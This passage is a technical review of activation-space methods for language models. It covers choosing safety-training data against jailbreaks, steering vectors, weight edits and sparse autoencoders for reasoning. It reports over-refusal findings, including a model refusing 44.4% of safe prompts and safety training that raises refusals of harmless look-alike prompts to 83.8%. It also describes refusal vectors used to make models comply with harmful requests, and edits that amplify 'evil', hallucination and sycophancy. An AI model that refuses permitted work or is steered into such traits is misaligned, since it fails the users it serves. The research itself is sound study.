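The strongest support for covering activation space comes from Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*. They select preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer. They represent a pair by the difference between the two answers' average activations, and project these differences onto PCA directions. From the projections they compute a feature vector for each pair, and then look for a set of pairs whose vectors are both long and different from each other. For two pairs with vectors of length q₁ and q₂ and similarity K, the quantity to maximise is essentially

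q₁² q₂² (1 − K²)

This is zero when the two vectors are identical (K = 1), however long they are.

After Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 10,000 pairs chosen by their activations from a pool of 259,000, attacks on it succeeded 4.4% of the time on average over four tests, compared with 19.1% for random pairs and 9.3% for pairs chosen by ordinary clustering. Without the term for variety, the method's average was 9.2%. At 30,000 pairs the term made almost no difference (3.4% against 3.9%), which fits the idea that avoiding redundancy matters most when data are scarce. But even the smaller set is 100 times as large as Kang and colleagues' largest.

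Variety in the answers can help too. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model away from its own harmful answers. Attack success fell from 75% to 36% when they collected those answers by ordinary sampling, and to 24% when they used a sampling method designed to find more varied ones. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), adding more attack types to training data from WildJailbreak improved resistance to attacks the model had not seen. The additions also made the training set larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement.

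Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, found less benefit from variety. They trained Llama and Qwen models with DPO on between one and 12 attack styles and between one and six harmful topics, then tested them on styles and topics left out of training. More variety reduced attack success in some cases, but not significantly overall, and the amount of data mattered more. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 examples, and they recommend using thousands of examples or more.

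This finding has mixed implications for AutoSkill. If attack styles are a poor guide to what a model needs, balancing by style might do no better than random choice, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But the finding also suggests that a developer who can afford 2,000 examples has little reason to choose 100 of them carefully. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the cost of their training runs at about $3 for the smaller models. Careful selection is more useful when examples are expensive to obtain, for instance because an expert has to write each answer, but the answers in this experiment are standard refusals.

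### Refusal of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score 2,000 out of 2,000 on both of Kang and colleagues' tests. They do not report how often their models refuse harmless requests, so some of AutoSkill's extra refusals could come from the model becoming more likely to refuse any request.

The harmless requests in the training data only partly protect against over-refusal, because none of them are disguised. The training set pairs every disguised prompt with a refusal and every plain one with a normal answer, so the model can fit the data perfectly by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. A more varied set of disguises could make this worse by teaching the model to refuse a wider range of harmless role-play and fiction. *CHASE* (2026) describes a model that resisted a broad range of attacks but also refused 44.4% of 250 safe prompts, particularly fictional scenarios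 and role-play.

The trade-off is clear in the results of Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They choose training prompts by the model's behaviour instead of its activations. For each jailbreak they sample 64 answers from the model and measure the share that are harmful. They keep prompts that succeed sometimes but not always, and compare training on the hardest half with training on a random half. They also try mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results on WildJailbreak were:

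| Training set | Successful attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random half, with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% |

When look-alikes were included, choosing the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half prevented another 2.8% of attacks but made the model refuse another 19% of harmless prompts. Most users would probably prefer the model trained on the random half.

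*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) proposes a way to find such failures from activations. In some reasoning models, the activations signal that a prompt should be refused, but this signal drops just before the model answers. The method measures the signal with a probe (a small classifier on the activations) and selects the examples where it drops most. Like farthest-point sampling, this could increase refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Kang and colleagues could check for this in AutoSkill using WildJailbreak, a data set they already use, because its test split includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

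## Steering a model along a derived skill

Kang and colleagues also add their skill directions to the activations while the model generates. They use this as a low-compute trial for choosing training data, but also present it as an intervention in its own right. Van der Weij and co-authors had already tried steering broad abilities in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024). They compared steering Llama 2's general coding ability with steering its Python ability, and found that the broad version worked about as well. They considered whether this was simply because the two vectors distorted the model to a similar degree, and found some evidence against it. A similar question applies to AutoSkill's experiment.

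### Results on MATH-500

Kang and colleagues added Llama3-8B's first direction at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, then steered towards the opposite pole at the same strengths. They compared the results with fine-tuning on the half of the traces nearest each pole.

| Intervention | Strength | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.38 | 71.00 | 3,193 |
| Fine-tuning, calculus pole | – | 46.25 | 76.00 | 3,153 |
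| Fine-tuning, discrete pole | – | 41.87 | 72.00 | 3,350 |
| Steering, calculus pole | 0.1 | 42.25 | 75.07 | 2,926 |
| Steering, calculus pole | 0.2 | 43.12 | 75.79 | 2,762 |
| Steering, calculus pole | 0.3 | 42.84 | 74.53 | 2,671 |
| Steering, calculus pole | 0.5 | 40.12 | 72.54 | 2,366 |
| Steering, discrete pole | 0.1 | 41.75 | 73.05 | 3,256 |
| Steering, discrete pole | 0.2 | 41.75 | 72.72 | 3,411 |
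| Steering, discrete pole | 0.3 | 41.34 | 74.20 | 3,642 |
| Steering, discrete pole | 0.5 | 39.75 | 73.14 | 3,985 |

Steering towards calculus at a strength of 0.2 worked best, raising Pass@1 by 1.74 points and Pass@8 by 4.79. Fine-tuning on the calculus half raised Pass@8 by about the same amount, but Pass@1 by nearly three times as much. At a strength of 0.5, steering in either direction lowered Pass@1 below the unsteered score.

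The unsteered score of 41.38 suggests that Kang and colleagues steered Llama after fine-tuning it on random traces, rather than steering the original model. The sample answers in the paper's appendix support this. In them, the steered Llama writes "Wait, but let me check again" and rechecks its steps, as reasoning models like the ones that wrote the traces often do. If Kang and colleagues did steer the fine-tuned model, a developer who had trained on the calculus half instead would have reached 46.25 with the same amount of training and no steering. Steering would be more useful if it also improved the calculus-trained model, but Kang and colleagues don't report testing this.

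### Direction or perturbation

Steering towards either pole raised Pass@8 at every strength. This is surprising if the direction stands for a skill, because a step towards symbolic calculus is also a step away from discrete reasoning. We can split the change in a score f into a part that is the same for both poles and a part that changes sign:

shared part = [f(α) + f(−α)]/2 − f(0)

directional part = [f(α) − f(−α)]/2

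| Strength | Pass@8, shared | Pass@8, directional | Entropy, shared | Entropy, directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.1 | +1.0 | −102 | −165 |
| 0.2 | +3.3 | +1.5 | −107 | −325 |
| 0.3 | +3.4 | +0.2 | −37 | −486 |
| 0.5 | +1.8 | −0.3 | −18 | −810 |

The change in entropy depends mostly on the steering direction and is almost exactly proportional to the steering strength. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. With Llama's vocabulary, a single token can contribute at most about 12 nats, so figures in the thousands must be totals over many tokens, and longer answers will tend to raise them. Steering towards calculus therefore makes the probabilities more concentrated, the answers shorter, or both.

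The sample answers fit this. One problem is to find the expected winnings from a die roll, which are 1/6. Steered towards calculus, Llama adds up the outcomes, checks the sum and gives 1/6. Steered towards the discrete pole, it also finds 1/6, but then it rechecks its work and gets −1/3 and then 0, and its reasoning about which numbers are composite becomes confused. This looks more like hesitation than "conceptual discrete reasoning", though it is only one example.

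For pass@8, by contrast, most of the gain is common to both poles, so little of it is specific to calculus or discrete mathematics.

The unsteered score of 71.00 may be low by chance, which would make all eight steered scores look like improvements because they are all compared with it. The three Pass@8 scores without steering are whole numbers and none of the steered ones are, which suggests that Kang and colleagues calculated the two kinds of score differently. The whole numbers again suggest a test of only 100 problems. If the problems' chances of success follow a beta distribution that fits the unsteered Pass@1 and Pass@8, a fresh set of eight answers would typically change Pass@8 by about 2.5 points (one standard deviation), compared with an average gain of 2.9 points across the eight steered settings.

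The gain could also be real but come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. Noise can make a model's answers more varied, which tends to raise Pass@8. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) uses this idea by appending random vectors to the model's input, without fine-tuning. In *PRISM* (2026), adding noise to a model not trained with it made the answers more diverse but lowered their quality by 3 to 6 points, while a model trained with noise improved on both. Variety is a less natural explanation for the gain at the calculus pole, where entropy fell. Shorter answers may have helped there, because Kang and colleagues cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, and a longer answer may not reach its conclusion by then. Counting the unfinished answers would test this.

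The steering results don't compare the skill direction with a random direction of the same length, so they don't show that its effect is larger or more useful. Kang and colleagues argue that the intervention is not random noise because entropy shifts and the response changes smoothly with the steering strength α. But a random vector could produce the same pattern, since for small α the change in the model's output scores is roughly proportional to α whatever vector is added.

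Other researchers have compared their steering vector with a random one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) derives a vector from the difference between a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the original, and measures how often the original follows a biasing cue in the prompt. The rate was 0.18 without steering, 0.87 with the vector and 0.18 with a random vector of about the same length. The researchers derived the vector from one half of the test items and measured its effect on the other half. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also uses random vectors of equal length, and fixes the layer and strength before looking at the test results. Kang and colleagues instead chose their best strength from four they tried on the test itself.

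There is also no comparison between steering and prompting. An obvious test would be to add an instruction such as "solve this by symbolic derivation, step by step" to the prompt and measure Pass@1 and Pass@8 again. If prompting worked as well as steering, most users would have little reason to steer.

Most steering vectors start from a human description, so Kang and colleagues are also wrong to say that skills described by humans cannot support this kind of intervention. They could, for instance, subtract the mean activation of the combinatorics traces from that of the calculus traces and steer with the difference. That would be the fairest test of whether PCA finds a better direction than a person would choose.

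### Writing the vector into the model

Steering normally needs extra code that changes activations during generation, and fast inference programs such as vLLM do not readily allow this. Kang and colleagues get around the problem by storing the vector in the model's biases. The last operation in a Llama layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. The architecture has room for a bias b at this point, which Llama 3 leaves unused:

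h' = h + Wx + b

Setting b to αw, where w is the layer's part of the skill direction, adds αw for every token. The modified model runs in ordinary software, and the change lasts until someone sets b back to zero. Steering Llama3-8B this way requires setting 131,072 numbers, one for each entry in the joined activation. The added vector is the same for every prompt, whereas some other methods compute it from the query.

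Adding each layer's part of the skill direction separately probably pushes the later layers further than intended, because the residual stream carries every addition forward. Suppose the intended shifts at the first three layers are 1, 2 and 3. If we add 1, 2 and 3, the activation after the third layer moves by 6 instead of 3, even before the layers react to the change. To get the intended shifts, we would have to add 1, 1 and 1.

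Training can also set the biases. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) gives each layer a vector that starts at zero and trains it. This method doesn't derive the direction from existing activations, but it is a useful comparison because it changes the model in the same place as methods that do.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, write a steering vector into a weight matrix instead. A task vector is normally the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights, so it requires a training run. Perin and colleagues avoid this by computing a steering vector s of length one from contrasting prompts and changing the matrix to

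W' = W + αsrᵀ, with r = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

Here μ is the average input to the matrix, the vᵢ are the input directions of W, and the σᵢ are its singular values, which measure how strongly W responds to each direction. For an input x, the edit adds α(r·x)s to the output, so the push is always along s, but its size and sign depend on x. For example, if W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and μ = (1, −1), then r = (2, −1). The average input gets a push of 3α, and the input (1, 1) gets a push of α. The input (−1, 1) gets −3α, so the edit can push the model the wrong way on an unusual input.

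They tested the edit on three character traits, using questions from *Persona Vectors*. A language model scored how strongly each trait came through, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Trait | Original | Steering | Weight edit | Ordinary task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Evil | 0.00 | 14.06 | 63.26 | 95.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | Hallucination | 17.03 | 61.51 | 98.55 | 94.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | Sycophancy | 3.60 | 63.86 | 94.64 | 89.55 |
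| Qwen 2.5 | Evil | 0.00 | 8.58 | 61.96 | 74.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Hallucination | 11.46 | 88.96 | 99.80 | 73.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Sycophancy | 4.35 | 90.46 | 89.78 | 60.13 |

The weight edit beat steering in five of the six cases. It still did better when Perin and colleagues applied both methods at the same layer of Llama over a range of strengths and compared how much general knowledge the model lost for a given amount of the trait.

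Perin and colleagues also tested whether edits combine, which matters for the claim that skills are compositional. They reversed the sign of the edits to suppress the traits, and gave the model a prompt that encouraged them. With all three edits at once, Llama's score on every trait fell from above 90 to below 2. Its GSM8K score rose from 77.10 to 79.15, but Qwen's fell from 78.54 to 69.60.

But the edits are far from independent. In Qwen, applying only the edit against hallucination reduced the evil score from 69.85 to 0.02 and the sycophancy score from 64.72 to 6.61. This may be because the edit makes the model less responsive to the prompt that encourages the trait, which would weaken any trait. We can't tell from this whether two reasoning skills would combine, and the edits have not yet been shown to make a model better at mathematics.

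### Steering during training

Another way to get a lasting effect is to steer the model only while it is training. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, do this for supervised fine-tuning. For each training problem, they take the average activation on the reference answer and subtract the average activation on the model's own answer:

δ = h(reference answer) − h(model's answer)

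During training, they rotate the model's activations a tenth of the way towards δ at one middle layer, on the answer tokens only. They test the model without this rotation, so any improvement must come from changes to the weights.

Chen and colleagues argue that the vector δ, which the model has during training but not afterwards, already supplies the difference in style and format, so the weights can learn what makes the answer correct. In support, they found that ordinary training moved the activations partly along δ, while training with δ moved them almost at right angles to it.

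They repeated several experiments with three random seeds:

| Model and task | Ordinary training | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.81 | 62.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 77.66 | 80.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 25.80 | 27.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 42.47 | 47.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH, answers from a reasoning model | 18.13 | 33.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, coding | 46.13 | 46.47 |

The 15-point gain in the fifth row is less impressive than it looks, because the vector only recovered part of the performance lost by choosing a bad teacher. The reasoning model's long answers were poor training material for such a small model. In the single-seed experiments, ordinary training on answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, gave 41.60 on the same test.

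Chen and colleagues included a random control. On GSM8K, adding each problem's own δ raised the small Qwen model's accuracy from 59.14% to 62.93%, while adding random noise at the same strength lowered it to 54.82%, so the direction matters here. Using the first five principal components of the δ vectors instead gave 59.29%, hardly better than ordinary training. PCA may have captured how the δ vectors vary between problems and lost what they have in common.

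When Chen and colleagues added the same vectors at inference, the vectors did not improve the original model or the ordinarily trained one, and they made the model that had trained with them worse. A direction that is useful for training may therefore not be useful for steering. AutoSkill differs in that it uses a direction to choose training data instead of changing activations during training, but its two uses of a direction also need separate evidence.

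For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues use a direction that runs from the average activation on wrong answers to the average on correct ones. It lets GRPO learn even from problems where every sampled answer is wrong. Their method ranks the wrong answers by how far they lie along the correct direction:

A = A(GRPO) + 0.1z, for wrong answers only

Here z is the answer's position along the direction, standardised within the group. Some wrong answers then get a positive advantage, so the model learns to imitate wrong answers that resemble correct ones. This could make the model worse if the direction reflected style more than correctness, but the results in mathematics were mostly good. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on GSM8K, rose from 26.60 to 32.00 on MATH-500. Results on code were mixed.

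### How a steering vector acts inside the model

A steering vector can affect attention in two ways. It can change which earlier tokens a head attends to, or it can change what the head copies from them. At token t, a head's output is

Σ aₜₛMhₛ, summed over the tokens s up to t

where the attention weights aₜₛ say where the head looks, and the matrix M determines what it copies. The weights for each t add up to one. If we add αv to every token and hold the weights fixed, the output becomes

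Σ aₜₛM(hₛ + αv) = Σ aₜₛMhₛ + αMv

The head contributes the same extra αMv regardless of which tokens it attends to, apart from some rescaling by the model's normalisation. A steering vector can therefore have an effect without changing the attention pattern.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that steering for refusal largely works this way. They computed a refusal vector for small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then used it to make the models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. To find which parts of the model carry the effect, they blocked one part at a time. For example, for each token of the answer, they recorded the model's attention weights without steering, then forced the steered model to use those weights.

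| What they blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in where attention looks | 8.83% |
| All changes in what attention copies | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on what attention copies | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on the feedforward networks | 45.17% |

Which tokens the model attends to clearly matters little here. The evidence that attention matters more than the feedforward networks is weaker, because the 64% includes changes that reach attention through other parts of the model, including the feedforward networks in earlier layers. When Cheng and colleagues blocked only the direct effects, the losses from attention and from the feedforward networks were nearly equal, and in two of the six comparisons the feedforward networks mattered more.

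Cheng and colleagues recovered 85% of the effect with about 10% of the connections between the models' parts. Random sets of connections twice that size recovered less than 10% in the models where they were tried. Cheng and colleagues also trained refusal vectors in two other ways. The resulting vectors were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but they worked through largely the same connections, and a set of connections found with one vector also worked for the others. This is better evidence that quite different vectors can have the same effect than Venkatesh and Kurapath's classifier scores are.

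Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of each vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, one vector still worked with all but nine of its 3,072 numbers set to zero.

We don't know how much of this applies to mathematical skills. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal and steered at one layer in each model, while AutoSkill adds a vector at every layer. A refusal also takes only a few tokens, whereas a proof may require the model to attend to particular earlier steps. Freezing the attention weights while steering along AutoSkill's first direction would show whether redirected attention matters more for mathematical skills than for refusal.

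### Letting a model choose its own vectors

In all these experiments, a researcher decides when to steer and in which direction. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute instead gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B a tool for adding any of 40 steering vectors to their own activations. The vectors represented states such as "focused", "creative" and "anxious", and the effects of real and fictional drugs. Black and Bloom computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on neutral stories from the average on about 150 stories told by a narrator in that state.

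In about 1,000 attempts at GSM8K problems, the models never used the tool unless told to. When the instructions required it, they most often chose vectors such as "focused" or "creative". Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed at about 82% to 84%.

Black and Bloom ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon and warn that the work is rough. They set the default strengths so that the models could easily recognise the vectors, and those strengths may be too high for arithmetic. A vector for "focused", built from stories about a focused narrator, may not make a model calculate more carefully. AutoSkill's directions come from worked mathematics, so a better test of whether a model can steer itself usefully would be to offer it those directions as tools, at strengths chosen on separate problems.

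## Reasoning skills found with sparse autoencoders

AutoSkill adds the same vector at every token of an answer. But solving a problem takes different kinds of steps, such as restating the question, calculating and checking, and a model may need a different vector for each. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) look for these steps with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They ask whether a model already has these behaviours before it is trained to reason.

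They study nine pairs of models. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a reasoning model, which is the same model trained further to work through problems at length. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, were trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers. Four others were trained by distillation, which here means SFT on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

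### Sorting sentences into behaviours

Venhoff and colleagues had the reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, which produced about 430,000 sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained SAEs on the averages. Each SAE had only 5 to 50 features, of which at most three could be active for a sentence. An SAE this small can't represent details of wording, so its features should capture the broadest differences between sentences.

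The language model o4-mini then read 200 sentences for each feature and described what they had in common. Other language-model judges rated how reliably the descriptions sorted new sentences, how well the sentences fitted and how distinct the categories were. Venhoff and colleagues used these ratings to choose a layer and a number of features for each model, ending up with 5 to 15 behaviours.

The ten behaviours for the smallest ORZ model include "algebraic manipulation steps", "stating known equations" and "answer declarations", but also "legal findings and conclusions", which is closer to a topic than to a way of reasoning. The same ambiguity appeared when a person labelled the 15 categories of ORZ-7B without seeing o4-mini's labels. Eight labels matched, six matched partly and one did not. Where they differed, the person tended to name a topic, such as "Calculate physical properties",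 and o4-mini named an operation, such as "Applying Known Formulas". Because o4-mini was prompted to give the sentences' "precise cognitive function", it may have supplied one even where the sentences mainly shared a topic.

### The hybrid model

An SAE finds directions that explain variance, and Venhoff and colleagues don't assume that those directions can also steer. They train new vectors for steering in the base model instead. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions, and at each token they check whether its top prediction is what the reasoning model actually wrote. Where it isn't, the SAE assigns a category c based on the reasoning model's activation, and the base model's activation h becomes

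h' = h + α(h, c)·v(c)

Here v(c) is the vector for that category and α is the steering strength, which a small network computes from h. Training adjusts the vectors and the network to make the reasoning model's token more likely, and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

When the hybrid model answers a new question, the base and reasoning models both predict each next token. If they agree, the hybrid outputs that token. If they disagree, the SAE assigns the reasoning model's activation to a category, and the base model generates the token with the matching vector added. The base model therefore generates all the text, while the reasoning model determines when to steer it and towards which behaviour.

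In one MATH-500 problem, |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. Qwen2.5-32B gets this wrong without steering. With steering on about 12% of its tokens, it first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, and then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17.

### How much of the gap the hybrid recovers

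To measure how close the hybrid comes to the reasoning model, Venhoff and colleagues calculate

share of the gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on MATH-500, ORZ-7B scores 87.6% and their hybrid scores 75.7%. The share is (75.7 − 63.9)/(87.6 − 63.9) = 11.8/23.7, or about 50%. The results for all nine pairs, in per cent, were:

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems | Tokens steered on MATH-500 |
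|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 | 5.9 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 4.9 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 5.9 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 | 12.0 |
| R1-Distill-8B | SFT | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 | 12.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
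| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 22.7 |

The hybrids recover an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning, with steering on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11%. That figure matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500 alone, and including the third test lowers it to 8.5%.

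The comparison is fairest at 32 billion parameters, where ORZ and R1-Distill share a base model and score about equally well on MATH-500 (95.8% and 97.5%). Steering raises the base model's score by 20.7 points in the ORZ hybrid and by only 5.4 in the distilled one. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is much weaker, because the base models differ and the distilled model scores 93.4% against 58.6% for ORZ. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the two kinds of reasoning model perform about equally well at similar sizes, so the difference in recovery must come from the vectors, though their table supports that premise only at the largest size.

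The highest percentages also occur where the gap between the base model and the ORZ model is small. ORZ-0.5B scores only 9.3 points higher than its base model on MATH-500, so recovering 95% of the gap means gaining 8.9 points. For the two larger ORZ models, the hybrids recover about half of the gap on the harder tests.

### Whether the base model already has the skills

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Their controls on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B support part of this. The full method recovers about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500, but only 20% to 28% when the category is chosen at random for each steered token. With random vectors of the same length as the trained ones, the hybrid does worse than the unsteered base model. Venhoff and colleagues used questions from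 outside the three tests to choose between three trained sets of vectors.

They also argue, less convincingly, that occasional steering with a handful of vectors carries too little information to reveal the answers. But 50 choices among ten vectors, which is plausible for a 500-token answer, can carry about 166 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only ten bits. A hidden code of this kind is unlikely, since nothing in the training encourages one. The reasoning model more likely acts as an error detector, because it will often disagree with the base model just when the base model is about to make a mistake. The random-category control keeps this signal, which may explain why it still recovers some of the gap.

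Whether the skills "already exist" in the base model also depends on how much training the vectors adds. Venhoff and colleagues optimised the vectors, along with a network that sets their strength, to reproduce another model's text, rather than reading them off the base model's activations. For the 1.5-billion-parameter ORZ pair, the vectors together contain at most about 23,000 numbers, while the network has nearly 800,000. The controls show that the network can't produce the gains by itself, but it may still contribute a lot to them. Repeating the experiment with a fixed strength for each category would measure its contribution.

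Prompting might also close some of the gap. The base model and the hybrid receive only the question in a bare question-and-answer format, while the reasoning model is also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare format so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but they report no score for the base model with the same instruction, which alone might give it some of the hybrid's improvement. In the smallest ORZ hybrid, about 30% of the steering goes to "answer declarations", so part of its gain may come from stating a clear final answer.

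The difference between reinforcement learning and distillation may also have a simpler explanation. A model that learns from its own answers probably keeps writing much like its base model, whereas a distilled model learns to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A few vectors may make up for a small difference in style but not a large one. One test would be to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on answers by ORZ-32B and build a hybrid from the result. If the hybrid recovered most of the gap, the source of the training text would matter more than the training method. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their optimisation may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

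The hybrid is a way of studying models and has little practical use, because it needs the reasoning model at run time, and running that model alone usually gives better answers with less compute. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are the most relevant to AutoSkill, which uses a closely related model and similar training data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised its MATH-500 score from 32.3% to 94.0%, while steering raised it only to 33.1%.

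### Steering reflection and backtracking

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steer a reasoning model with directions taken from the SAE itself. For their method, RISE, they had R1-Distill-1.5B solve 500 training problems from MATH, then split the solutions into steps and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activation at the end of each step.

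The training uses no labels, but picking out a particular behaviour does. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) and everything else. Zhang and colleagues took the features most active during reflection, dropped those that were also active during other behaviours, and averaged the rest into a reflection vector w. While the model generates, they change how much of w its activation contains at the end of each step:

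h' = h + αw(w·h)

If w has length one, α = −1 removes this component entirely and α = 1 doubles it. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the number of reflection steps changed steadily with α. (The paper prints the formula for this test with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its other results.)

| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

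Removing the component still leaves 81% of the reflection, so the model doesn't depend on this direction to check its work. The direction also affects reflection outside mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, Zhang and colleagues raised reflection from 53.2 steps to 62.8 by amplifying the direction and lowered it to 45.4 by suppressing it.

They also looked for a behaviour that is hard to define by particular words. They searched for features that make the model's next-token probabilities more concentrated, and called the result a confidence vector. The vector reduced reflection on AIME25 from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. They then combined three such vectors, learning the mixture separately for each problem, which raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and cut the number of tokens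 by 13.7%.

Zhang and colleagues steer after the model's last layer, which limits what their experiments can show. The model uses activations at that point only to compute scores for the next token, and later tokens can't attend to the change because no layers remain. A vector added at the end of a step can therefore act only through the first token of the next step, for instance by making "Wait" more likely. The model then continues from that word as it normally would. Their count of opening words fits this, since steps began with "Wait" less often under the confidence vector and with numbers more often. An obvious control would be to raise or lower the scores of such words directly. If that worked as well, controlling reflection in this way would not require an SAE.

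### The cue-word objection

A feature could also respond to the word "wait" without representing any decision to change course. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why SAEs may favour such cues. Suppose an activation has a value of 1 along a cue direction, and the rest of the behaviour is spread over 100 other directions with a value of 0.1 along each. The two parts are equally long, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. An SAE with these directions as its features might minimise

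|h − ĥ|² + 0.4 × (sum of the feature amounts)

The best solution shrinks every amount by 0.2 and sets any amount smaller than 0.2 to zero, so it keeps 0.8 of the cue and none of the rest. This assumes that the rest of the behaviour varies freely from one wording to another. If paraphrases shared a direction of their own, an SAE could learn that direction too.

Ma and colleagues tested whether cue words activate the features in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They added to the web text a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. In the main experiments, the effect was large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) for 23% to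 66% of the features.

For each feature that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that would activate the feature to over half its maximum and paraphrased reasoning that would activate it to less than 5% of the maximum. Ma and colleagues analysed 248 features this way and judged none to be genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

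None of the 248 features passed, but the test is very strict. With up to ten rounds, a capable model might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the same procedure on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for a famous landmark, would show how many of those pass. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

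Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment with three features of Gemma-3-12B. None improved accuracy on AIME or on science questions. They describe the changes as minimal, although one feature lowered the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Strong steering can damage a model whatever the feature represents, so this result is weak evidence about whether the features are cues.

### How far the earlier studies answer it

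Ma and colleagues tested SAEs with at least 16,384 features, trained on single tokens. Venhoff and colleagues average over sentences, which gives some protection against the problem, because the activation at "wait" makes up only a twentieth of the average for a 20-token sentence. But the hybrid loses this protection when it runs, because it applies the SAE to one token's activation at a time, even though the SAE was trained on averages. The categories also rely on particular phrases. For example, the description of "algebraic manipulation steps" lists "Substituting" and "Therefore, we have" as signs, and the prompt had asked o4-mini to mention common phrases.

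The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the categories are useful, since choosing them at random removes most of it. But the gain could still come from cue words. Ma and colleagues note that simple changes in wording can also improve results on reasoning tests. The most direct check would be to insert each category's typical opening phrase as text at the points where the hybrid now adds a vector. If the text closed as much of the gap as the vectors do, the vectors would mainly be making the base model write those phrases.

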